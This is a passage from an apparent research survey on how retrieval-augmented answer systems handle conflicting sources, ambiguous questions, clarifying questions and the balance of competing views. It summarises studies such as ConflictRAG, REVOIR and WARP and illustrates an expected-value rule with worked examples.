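*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its response by the type of conflict. The system compares documents in pairs and labels each pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, a difference of opinion or no conflict. For factual conflicts, it ranks the sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and relies on the best. For temporal conflicts, it gives priority to the latest source. It presents every view when the sources differ in opinion.

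The researchers tested ConflictRAG on 500 questions, most with conflicts that GPT-4o had inserted, and not on CONFLICTS. Its small classifier identified the type of conflict correctly 74.3% of the time and was least accurate on conflicts of opinion. Artificial conflicts are probably easier to classify than real ones. Without the labels, the system treated every conflict as factual and the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%, which is more direct evidence that the type matters.

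ConflictRAG has no category for ambiguous questions. It would have to treat Jordan's two birth years either as a factual conflict, and choose one, or as a difference of opinion. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring sources for consistency may favour an incorrect majority. Removing the consistency score made the choice of source only 2.1% less accurate, so the system could do without it.

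Mishra and colleagues instead trained four open models to judge whether each document supports an answer, then name one of the five categories, and only then answer. Some of the training examples came from CONFLICTS, so the researchers tested the models on 736 new examples. With detailed instructions, 66% to 81% of replies suited the category before training, depending on the model, and 78% to 82% did afterward. The model that scored highest before training got slightly worse. Giving the trained models the true category added only 1.3 percentage points on average.

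The training made a much bigger difference to whether the models refused to answer when the documents were inadequate, raising their F1 score for refusals from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. CONFLICTS doesn't test such refusals, because Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 questions for which Google found nothing relevant. A system also needs to check whether the documents answer the question, since they can disagree without any of them answering it.

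### Conflicts that disappear on the full page

Google's search results for "When did Toyota first come?" show dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. Cattan and colleagues found that the full articles refer to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars, although the snippets seem to contradict each other. They therefore gave the annotators and models a longer passage from each page, up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words).

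A system that reads only the snippets might call two of the dates wrong or report a dispute among historians that doesn't exist. The contradiction graph carries a similar risk because it compares short answers. If the model reduces each page to a year, the comparison leaves out the words that would explain why the years differ.

A longer passage can also contain evidence for both sides of a question. In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues describe a page that cites research suggesting cats can read human emotions, then concludes that there is no evidence they can read thoughts. A human had labelled the page as supporting the claim that cats understand emotions, but the model labelled it as contradicting the claim. In a sample of 50 such errors, 11 involved a page that was inconsistent with itself. Another 28 came from mistakes in the answer key, including outdated answers.

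### Disputes that are partly about definitions

The answer to "Who has the biggest airport?" is Saudi Arabia (King Fahd International) if size means land area, and Atlanta if it means passenger numbers. Cattan and colleagues classify these answers as complementary, and a reply that states both measures resolves the disagreement.

Unlimited vacation is harder because surveys may still disagree once it is clear what "beneficial" means. The system should repeat the one-person test separately for each meaning. If it runs the test only once, it will present a real dispute about the evidence as only a difference in wording.

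The category can also depend on whose definition the designers accept. The benchmark's instructions illustrate misinformation with the capital of Israel, giving Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and calls it the capital, but most countries do not recognise it as the capital and keep their embassies in Tel Aviv. A source that names Tel Aviv may well be wrong, but a reply that only corrects it would hide a well-known dispute over Jerusalem's status. Khatri and colleagues copied these instructions word for word, so their models received the same example.

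### New findings that look like a minority view

When another country recognises same-sex marriage, the first page to update the number of countries contradicts every older page. Suppose the top result gives the new figure and the other nine give the old one. With the rank weights used earlier, the new figure has a weight of 1.00 and the old one 5.51, or only 18% as much support for the new figure, so the detector from the previous section would not flag a split. A system therefore has to check dates before it discards small groups.

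Preferring the newest source is safe when the world has changed, as with a count of countries, but riskier when only the evidence has changed. A new study of fasting and diabetes doesn't make earlier studies outdated in that way, because the effect they tried to measure is presumably still the same. The new study may correct them or may itself be wrong. Until other researchers have examined it, "conflicting research outcomes" is the better label. Official advice falls between these cases. ConflictRAG gives the example of a recommended vitamin D intake of 400 units in a 2010 guideline and 600 to 800 in a 2020 one. The newer guideline is the current recommendation, but that alone doesn't prove its figure is closer to what the body needs.

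Models may use publication dates less than one would expect. When Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the 12 models they tested. The researchers think the models rely on clues in the text, such as "former" or "as of". If so, a model could easily miss that a page is outdated when its wording gives no hint of its age.

### What each mistake costs

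The same wrong label can cause very different harms depending on the actual kind of disagreement. Some of these examples are replies that Cattan and colleagues judged failures, and the others are hypothetical.

| Actual category | Mistaken for | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Dispute | The reply expresses doubt about when the Titanic sailed |
| Complementary | Misinformation | The reply gives 1963 and treats the professor's birth year as an error |
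| Complementary | Dispute | The reply describes a debate over which airport is biggest |
| Dispute | Complementary | The reply says the benefits of fasting depend on the person, and omits that the research conflicts |
| Dispute | Misinformation or outdated | The reply gives one side and drops the other |
| Outdated | Dispute | The reply sets 258 visitors to the International Space Station against "over 260", when a newer source gives 279 |
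| Misinformation | Complementary | The reply says *Prison Break* "premiered" on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May |

Mistakes that remove an answer are the hardest for readers to notice. If a response wrongly presents two sources as disagreeing about airports when they only used different measures, readers can still see both airports and the measure used for each. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for labelling a source wrong or outdated than for labelling it complementary.

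But a system that never rejects anything would present false claims as respectable opinions. This can happen even without a debate. In the *Prison Break* reply, the model invented a distinction between "premiered" and "released" so that both dates could be true.

The system also doesn't have to treat its first choice of category as certain. In the tests with planted errors, most decision models gave misinformation a higher probability when a false source was present, even though they often chose another category. A system could use that probability to decide when to look for more evidence before dropping a source. Khatri and colleagues suggest testing whether such probabilities can guide the reply when the category is uncertain, but have not yet done so.

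## Choosing between one answer, several answers and a clarifying question

Once a system recognises a question as ambiguous, it can answer the most likely reading, answer several readings, or ask the user which one they mean. Giving two birth years for Michael Jordan takes only one extra line. But few people would want a birth year for everyone with that name, and most would rather not be asked to clarify something they consider obvious.

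### An expected-value rule

One way to choose is to put a value on each outcome and average over the readings the user might have in mind. Suppose an answer to the right reading is worth 1. An answer to the wrong reading, with nothing to warn the user, costs w. Every answer after the first costs r, because the user has to read it and work out which one applies. A clarifying question costs a, for the delay and the effort of replying. If the likeliest of n readings has probability p, the replies are worth:

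- one answer: p − w(1 − p)
- all n answers: 1 − r(n − 1)
- a clarifying question: 1 − a

The table uses w = 1, r = 0.15 and a = 0.25. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Possible readings | One answer | All answers | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Two, at 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Three, equally likely | −0.33 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Four, equally likely | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

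Each additional interpretation of a question makes the list of answers longer, but asking a clarifying question takes the same effort however many interpretations there are, so asking is better once there are three or more equally likely ones. With two interpretations, giving a single answer is better than listing both only if the likelier interpretation has a probability above 92.5%.

The system doesn't have to list every reading. Including a reading with probability q raises the expected value by q(1 + w) and lowers it by r, so it is worthwhile only if q is above r/(1 + w), which is 7.5% here. If three readings have probabilities of 55%, 43% and 2%, answering the first two has an expected value of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for answering all three and 0.75 for asking a clarifying question.

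The values of r and w depend on the setting. Lists are harder to follow when a device reads them aloud. If that raises r to 0.4, two answers are worth only 0.60 and asking becomes the better choice. For a question about the dose of a medicine, w might be 5, and a single answer would beat listing two only if the reading it assumes were at least 97.5% likely.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a similar formula. It scores an answer's accuracy from 0 to 100, then subtracts a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the final answer. The highest penalty for a question, 20 points, is close to the 0.25 used here. At the middle penalty of 0.7 points a word, an r of 0.15 would offset about 21 extra words. But the formula has no equivalent of w, so a misleading answer scores zero, the same as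 a useless one, and guessing scores higher than it should.

### Answering first and accepting corrections

The rule above assumes that a wrong reading goes unnoticed, but the user can correct it if the answer includes the assumed reading. Suppose having to make a correction reduces the value of the exchange by 0.4, which is more than the reduction for replying to a question because the user has to read a wrong answer first. If the two readings have probabilities of 60% and 40%, answering with the more likely one and waiting for a correction is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, compared with 0.75 for asking. Answering first is better here because the user only has to respond when the guess is wrong, instead of every time.

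*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts several clarifying questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and estimates how much the reply would improve the final answer. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

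This differs from asking whichever question removes the most uncertainty. If someone asks who directed a film, learning whether they saw it at the premiere or in a cinema removes some uncertainty but can't change the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran a version in which simulated users could correct a wrong answer. In their comparison using a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions than it had when corrections were impossible, and its combined total of questions and corrections was lower too. Both figures rose for every other method.

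A user can correct a mistake only if they can spot it. Someone who wants the basketball player's birth year will notice at once if the answer says "the professor was born in 1956", but may not if it gives only "1956".

### Estimating the probabilities and costs

The number of retrieved pages is a poor guide to what the user means. In the earlier example, five pages gave the basketball player's birth year and four gave the professor's, but that doesn't mean there is a 44% chance that the user is asking about the professor. Earlier users' choices between the two people, or the rest of the conversation, would be better evidence. If the user has just been asking about machine learning, the professor becomes much more likely.

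A company that runs an answer system could estimate by experiment how much each approach inconveniences users. It could ask a clarifying question for a random half of ambiguous queries, list the readings for the other half, and compare how many people leave, rephrase the query or say they got what they needed. Varying the length of the list would help to estimate r. The harm from silently answering the wrong reading is harder to measure because the people affected don't know about it. The company could show a sample of users all the readings afterwards and ask which one they had meant, but somebody would still have to judge how much harm the mistake does.

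Researchers have mostly left this measurement for later. Berant and colleagues assume the costs are given and suggest inferring them from user feedback in future work. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it demands, across tasks with different stakes, from casual games to medical diagnosis.

In nearly all the experiments described here, a language model also plays the user. It replies whenever it can, whereas a person might get annoyed or give up. These experiments can therefore show whether a reply improves the answer, but not how many people would bother to give one. Berant and colleagues expect that some people dislike long answers and would rather have a conversation, while others want to avoid extra exchanges but might accept them while driving. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Any value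 for a is a guess until someone tests these methods on real users.

### What a question can and cannot settle

A user can tell the system what they mean and what circumstances apply to them. They can say which Michael Jordan they have in mind, or which city they live in when they ask whether public transport is faster than driving. But they can't say which of two surveys is right, since they would not need to ask if they knew.

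The question about unlimited vacation needs both a clarifying question and an answer that presents the disagreement. Suppose five pages say it benefits employees and five say it doesn't. Three of the favourable pages report on satisfaction and two on days taken, while two of the unfavourable pages report on satisfaction and three on days taken. In 13 of the 25 pairs of opposing pages, the two pages report on different things and may both be right. Asking whether "beneficial" means days taken or satisfaction removes those apparent conflicts. If the user says days taken, five relevant pages remain, two in favour and three against. Another question won't settle that disagreement, so the answer has to show it.

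A badly chosen clarifying question can lead to a one-sided answer. If the system asks "Are you interested in the benefits or the drawbacks?", most people will pick one, and the system will then leave out the other. A clarifying question should ask what the user means or what their circumstances are, and should never ask them to choose between conclusions.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions under which asking a clarifying question is ideal: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, the system could not have found the right answer without the reply, and it can answer correctly once it has the reply. A dispute among sources fails the second condition because the user cannot resolve it.

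Extra searching has the opposite limitation, since it can turn up more evidence on a dispute but can't reveal what the user meant. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested models on search tasks with deliberate ambiguities. At ambiguous steps, models succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. The models chose when to ask, so the steps may have differed in difficulty, and the simulated user's reply always contained a clue that identified the right answer. Even so, the low success rate after repeated searching suggests that the models were searching the web for something only the user knew.

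### Kinds of ambiguity

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions into six kinds, plus a category for the rest. The examples below come from the paper, and the last column adds a question a system could ask.

| Kind | Example | What the system could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | In which year? |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several characters have this name) | Which programme or film is he in? |
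| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version? |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Which countries, or the site of a particular battle? |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A translation of the phrase, or the name of the flower? |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | In which country? |

Models don't detect all of these kinds of ambiguity equally. Their explanations of why a question was ambiguous cited shared names more often than people's explanations did, and scope much less often. A system that relies on a model's judgement is therefore likely to detect that "Michael Jordan" could mean either of two people, but may miss that "the war" could mean one front or all of them.

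### How often models ask

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 of AmbigQA's Google queries, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 recognised 15%. But when asked to answer the questions, the models requested clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, even counting replies that also gave an answer.

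Supplying Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions rarer still, at 0% to 2.4%. This matters for answer systems because they always supply documents. The passages also made several models less likely to recognize that a question was ambiguous. For GPT-4o, recognition fell from 80% to 62%. Passages that contain an answer seem to make the question look as if it has only one answer.

The study's title slightly overstates the models' ability, because six of the ten also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but also 62% of the clear ones. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may be a tendency to say "ambiguous" when the prompt raises the possibility. The model that asked for clarification most often, a small Claude model, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

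Most of those models are now old, but newer ones also ask too few questions. Tao and colleagues tested 11 models from around the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Their 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contained about 2.2 ambiguities each, and the models asked between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per task. When warned that the task might be ambiguous, the ten models with usable results asked between 0.42 and 1.40 questions per task, and their average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after the warning, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

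More reasoning time doesn't seem to make models ask more clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the interpretation it had already assumed. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) similarly reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions about ambiguous programming requests with its reasoning mode on.

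### Whether asking leads to the right answer

A system that asks a clarifying question also has to use the reply. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 173 questions about company accounts. One asks for Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its main division. GPT-5 asked at least one clarifying question on 98.8% of the items, but gave the intended answer on only 20.2%. When the researchers told it the intended reading at the start, it got 95.4% right. Forcing it to ask four questions lowered its score to 1.5%.

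Newer models had similar trouble in a pilot with 50 of the questions. With search alone, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 46% correctly and GPT-5.6 answered 36%. When they could also ask the user questions, the figures were 44% and 30%.

However, the test is unusually hard. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so the model could not ask the most natural question, "The whole company or one division?" The researchers also removed items on which a model often guessed the intended reading. People who took the same test asked questions on all 50 items and got only 30% right. The results show that asking does not guarantee a right answer, but a user's reply is probably wasted less often in ordinary conversation.

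Such failures reduce the expected value of asking. If one reply in ten still leads to a silent wrong answer, a clarifying question is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.55 instead of 0.75. With four equally likely readings, asking is then no better than listing all four.

People may also not realise that there is anything to clarify. Five annotators who read the questions and source passages in *FinInteract* reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. A bare "What do you mean?" would puzzle a user who hadn't noticed one, so the clarifying question needs to name the choices.

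### Deriving a question from the groups

A system can draw those choices from the groups of documents it has already found. As in AmbigQA, it can rewrite the question for each group so that only that group's answer fits. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) requires each rewritten question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two rewritten questions with the same answer count as the same clarification, however different their wording.

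Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The rewritten questions differ only in the year, so the system should ask, "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" For a question about Michael Jordan, it should ask whether the user means the basketball player or the professor.

Tang and colleagues used this to check candidate answers. The model repeatedly lists every answer it can generate, and the method pools the lists. For each answer, the model rewrites the question and answers the new version afresh several times. The method keeps the original answer only if it is the most common response and appears often enough to pass a threshold. In seven of the 12 combinations of four models and three datasets tested, this recovered the set of answers within a model's knowledge better than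 the alternatives did. Most of the benefit came from discarding false answers, though the method also discarded a few true ones.

An answer system could start from its groups of documents instead of the model's own lists, though Tang and colleagues did not test this. The false birth year of 1998 should then fail the check, because the documents don't describe a third Michael Jordan born that year. Starting from the groups could also show when a clarifying question is pointless. If the system can't write different questions for the "yes" and "no" groups of documents about vacation without mentioning their conclusions, the sources disagree about the same thing and the user can't resolve the disagreement.

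Any distinction used to explain why answers differ has to come from the documents, because models can easily invent one. Baan and colleagues had models examine ten of their own draft answers before deciding whether to answer, ask or decline. When the drafts named different actors for one film role, a model sometimes explained the difference by inventing film adaptations. Asking the user to choose between two invented films is arguably better than asserting a wrong name, but it would confuse anyone who knows the subject.

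### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues distinguish a question's world ambiguity, the full set of valid answers across its readings, from its model ambiguity, the subset that a particular model can give. For example, a model that can answer for both *Jungle Book* films faces a choice that a model limited to the 2016 film does not. In their tests, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

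They propose that a model should decline to answer if it knows no valid answer, reply directly if it knows one, and ask if it knows several. Asking helps only if the model can use the reply. Baan and colleagues tested this by giving models questions with the ambiguity already removed. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 59% to 69%, but that of the small model Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the facts, so a clarifying question would have wasted the user's time.

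For an answer system, though, the rule needs two changes. First, it should use the world ambiguity, because the user's loss depends on that regardless of what information the model has. If the model has information about only the 2016 film, a user who means the 1967 one still gets the wrong name. A system that can search should therefore look for other readings before it decides that there is only one. Second, the rule should include the option of giving several answers. A model that has information about both voice actors can name them in one sentence, which will often be better than asking a clarifying question.

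### Training models to ask

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, perhaps partly because of how companies train them. In the usual method, people compare replies to a message and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this method penalises such questions. Raters see only the next reply, and a complete answer based on an unstated assumption looks more helpful than a question the user has not yet answered.

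They instead judge a clarifying question by what happens later in the conversation. Suppose one simulated user means the 1967 *Jungle Book* and another means the 2016 film. A direct answer satisfies only one of them. If the model asks which film they mean, each user replies and the model answers again. If both are then satisfied, training favours the clarifying question. If the question doesn't help and only one user is satisfied, the two approaches tie, and training favours the direct answer because it saves a step.

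With three small models, this training raised the F1 score of final answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points compared with training on ordinary ratings, but those versions asked a clarifying question every time. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% to 61% of questions and lost much of the improvement. One version's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected by chance.

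Some of the gain may also have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Always asking improved the answers to clear questions too, and the simulated user had access to the right answer when it replied. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possible answers without stating the right one.

Berant and colleagues trained a small model to choose between giving one answer, giving several answers and asking a clarifying question. One copy of the model played the user and another played the assistant, whose instructions stated the penalty for each clarifying question and each word. For each user question, the researchers generated many conversations and found which sequence of actions scored best on average across the possible readings. They used the average because a lucky guess can score well in a single conversation. They then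 trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

The trained assistant asked a clarifying question for about 40% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. It asked less often as the penalty for asking rose, and gave several answers less often as the penalty per word rose. Larger models that only received the penalties in their instructions handled them less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash increased its rate of asking from 24% to 50% when the penalty for asking was higher. Gemini 3 Flash reduced its rate from 34% to 22%, but gave several answers so often that it scored worse overall on ambiguous questions.

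A designer who wants the expected-value rule applied exactly may do better to calculate it outside the model. The model can list the possible readings and estimate their probabilities, and a short script can then compare the expected values of the options.

### When no reply is possible

Sometimes nobody will answer a clarifying question. A summary above search results appears once, and many readers leave right after it, while other queries may come from another program. In those cases the system should say which meaning it assumed and mention the main alternatives: "Michael Jordan, the basketball player, was born in 1963. The computer scientist Michael I. Jordan was born in 1956."

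If there are only a few likely readings, the expected-value rule still favours answering each of them. With many, the list becomes too long, and stating the assumed reading matters more. Suppose an answer to the wrong reading scores −0.3 when the system states its assumption, because the user can see the mistake and search again. With ten equally likely readings, a single answer has an expected score of −0.80 without that statement and −0.17 with it, while a list of all ten answers scores −0.35. All three scores are negative, but stating the assumption improves the single answer's score by 0.63 and takes only a few words. For "Who was the president?", the system might give the current president of the user's country, say that it has assumed this, and invite the user to add a year or another country.

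Designers can easily lose those few words when they ask for brevity. Baan and colleagues found that instructions to be concise made answers up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy. But the shorter answers often dropped the phrase that showed which reading the model had assumed, such as "the FIFA World Cup" in a reply about a world cup. The omission barely affects accuracy scores, but a reader who meant the rugby competition cannot tell that the answer is about football. An instruction to keep answers short should therefore also require the model to name the person, place, date or version that its answer refers to.

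## How much room each view should get

A clarifying question can't settle a real dispute, so the system usually has to describe more than one view and decide how much of the answer to give each. This is mostly a matter of length, but position also matters because readers are more likely to notice a view in the first sentence than one in the last.

### Four rules

The simplest rule gives every view equal room. It suits disputes about values, where no study could show that one side is right, and it needs little judgement once the system has a list of views. It also resists flooding, because a company that publishes fifty pages in favour of its product gets no more space than if it had published one. The quota described earlier, of two documents for, two against and one neutral, is close to this rule.

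A second rule is to give each view room in proportion to how many people or sources hold it. For some questions, those shares are the answer. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Someone who asks what guests think needs both numbers. Giving both views equal room would hide that most guests were satisfied, and a summary of the reviews that best match the question might leave out the noise complaints.

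The room a view gets can also depend on the strength of its evidence. If a question has a true answer, the number of people who believe something matters much less than their reasons, and one large, careful trial can outweigh a thousand blog posts. This rule is most useful to readers who will act on the answer.

The last rule is coverage, which requires every reasonable view to appear but doesn't set how much space each gets. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions that a public treats as acceptable. The best argument for coverage is that readers can discount a view that gets too much space, but they can't consider one they never see. Coverage is also less sensitive to errors in measuring popularity or evidence, because it doesn't use either to allocate space.

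### One case under all four rules

Suppose someone asks whether employees take more days off when their company offers unlimited vacation. In this invented case, the search finds 20 pages. Sixteen (80%) say employees take more days off, three say fewer, and one says it depends on whether the company sets a minimum. Only three strong studies exist. One found that employees took more days off, and two found that they took fewer.

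| Rule | More days | Fewer days | Depends on a minimum | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal room | 33% | 33% | 33% | Nobody knows |
| Share of pages | 80% | 15% | 5% | Almost certainly more |
| Share of strong studies | 33% | 67% | 0% | Probably fewer |
| Coverage | Some | Some | Some | Depends on how the system divides the space |

The same 20 pages can therefore lead readers to opposite beliefs, depending on how much room each view gets. Dividing the room by share of pages is the worst option here, especially if most of the 16 favourable pages repeat the one favourable study. But dividing it by share of studies leaves out the suggestion about a minimum, which might explain why the studies disagree.

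All the rules are less exact than they look in the table. In an answer of ten sentences, 5% is half a sentence, so a proportional rule needs either a minimum or a cut-off. "In proportion to the evidence" is also ambiguous. As with the six-to-five vote described earlier, opposing results cancel out, so if each study independently had an 80% chance of being right, "fewer days" would be 80% likely. The rule could then give that view 67% of the room, to match its share of the studies, or 80%, to match its probability.

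### False balance

The main danger of giving views equal room is false balance, which means presenting them as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. This was a problem in journalism long before answer systems existed. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it.

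Experiments suggest that presenting both sides of an issue when the evidence strongly favors one misleads people about what experts think. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had people read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People whose article presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided, than people whose article reported only the evidence against a link.

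Giving the numbers doesn't always stop readers from misjudging how much experts agree. For a 2016 paper on false balance, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. All participants saw these counts, but those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling apart the issues on which economists largely agreed and those on which they were split. The opposing comments seem to be more memorable than the counts.

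In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that two-sided articles about climate change lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, and that statements about where the evidence lay reduced this effect. An answer system could therefore describe a minority view and add that few specialists hold it. Koehler's result is a reason to say so in words, close to the view, rather than rely on a number elsewhere in the answer.

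Answer systems are especially prone to this error because a search for each side will find something to support almost any position.

### Treating a live dispute as settled

A system that tries too hard to avoid false balance can give a well-supported view too little room. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. Some specialists in airborne particles already disagreed. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the organisation later accepted that the virus can spread this way. An answer system that followed the most authoritative source that spring would have given only one side of an open dispute, and a reader might have decided not to bother with ventilation.

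Whether false balance or premature certainty is worse depends on the question. False balance can lead people to reject something well established, such as the safety of a vaccine. Premature certainty can lead them to skip an easy precaution, and they may lose some trust in the source when the advice changes. A sentence such as "Health authorities think this is unlikely, but some specialists dispute it" can guard against both. It mentions the minority view and shows that it is a minority view, without giving it half the answer.

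### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. The policy explicitly rules out weighting a view by its popularity among editors or the general public.

The policy also includes a test from Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in the general article, though it may deserve an article of its own. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't need to discuss the belief that it is flat.

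This rule is proportional but counts only reliable sources. If 12 of the 16 favourable pages in the vacation case came from companies that sell vacation-management software, an editor would probably exclude them, leaving four pages for more days, three for fewer and one for "it depends". The shares would change from 80–15–5 to about 50–38–13. If a good review of the research then appeared and supported the findings of the two unfavourable studies, an editor would probably give it more weight than several news articles, which would bring the result closer to that of the evidence rule.

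Wikipedia's standard is hard to copy because an answer system has only a second or two to judge sources that editors can argue about for weeks, and it starts again with each question. The standard is also deliberately slow. Wikipedia waits for reliable sources to take up a new finding, so its rule would have favoured the official position during the early dispute over airborne spread.

### The case for matching the distribution of opinion

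In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that designers have built answer systems as if every question had a correct answer. They surveyed 36 benchmarks and found only one that tests how well systems summarise opinions.

They contrast asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. Uncertainty about the tax rate comes from ignorance, and more documents should bring the system closer to a single answer. More documents about the owners' opinions should bring it closer to the true spread of opinion. The owners will still disagree however many documents the system reads, so an answer that leaves out their disagreement is wrong.

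That is a good argument for questions about what people think, but not for every contested question. Whether aspartame causes cancer is a matter of fact, even if nobody is sure of the answer. By Agrawal and colleagues' distinction, it belongs with the tax rate, so a system has no reason to reproduce the share of writers who believe each answer.

To show that retrieval can represent opinion better, the researchers had a model label the opinions in each document, and some details about its author, before the system indexed it. On seller forums and hotel reviews, this brought the mix of opinion in the retrieved documents 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. Five annotators compared answers to 48 forum questions and preferred the new system's 79.2% of the time. However, the documents retrieved from the forums came from a narrower range of sellers, covering 68% of the business-size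 categories, compared with 78% before.

Matching the overall shares can also hide errors about particular groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two hypothetical groups of equal size. In one, 80% prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall figure of 50%.

### Proportion against coverage in WARP's tests

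WARP, by an overlapping team, is a practical method for choosing documents that match a target distribution of opinion. It scores each document from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) in steps of ten. It then uses the Wasserstein-1 distance to measure how far the chosen documents are from the target. This distance is the smallest average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other.

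Suppose 60% of a hotel's reviews score +20 and 40% score −20. If the system picks five reviews that all score +20, 40% of the weight has to move 40 points to match the full set, so the distance between the selection and the full set is 0.4 × 40 = 16. With four positive reviews and one negative, the distance is 0.2 × 40 = 8, and with three and two it is zero. Mistaking a furious review for a delighted one adds six times as much distance as mistaking it for a slightly less furious one, whereas common alternative measures treat the two mistakes alike.

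WARP's basic version adds one document at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the selection closest to the target. It reduced the distance to the target from 13.6 with ordinary search to 2.8 on hotel reviews, and from 13.3 to 4.1 on car reviews. On seller forums, where fewer than half of the retrieved documents discussed the right topic, a version that also accounts for relevance reduced the distance from 10.3 to 5.9.

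Thakur and colleagues then tested whether the better selection improved the written answers, and whether the result depended on the definition of fairness. Five language models acted as judges, comparing answers based on five documents with answers from ordinary search. Under the proportional definition, the judges received the true distribution and chose the answer whose emphasis matched it better. Under the coverage definition, they chose the answer that mentioned more distinct views, including rare ones. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary search.

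| How the system chose documents | Wins on proportion | Wins on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| WARP, basic version | 34% | 38% |
| Spreading documents across the opinion scale | 26% | 35% |
| Avoiding similar documents (MMR) | 13% | 26% |
| At random | 16% | 13% |

(Low percentages don't mean that ordinary search usually won. In the main test, which mixed the two definitions, 62% of WARP's comparisons were ties and only 5% were losses.)

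MMR's results depend heavily on the definition, since it won twice as often on coverage as on proportion. WARP came first on both, so matching the proportions did not reduce its coverage here. This is probably because opinion on most of these topics fell mainly into two or three of the seven points, so five documents could represent nearly all of it. A strictly proportional selection needs 20 documents to include one for a view that 5% of people hold.

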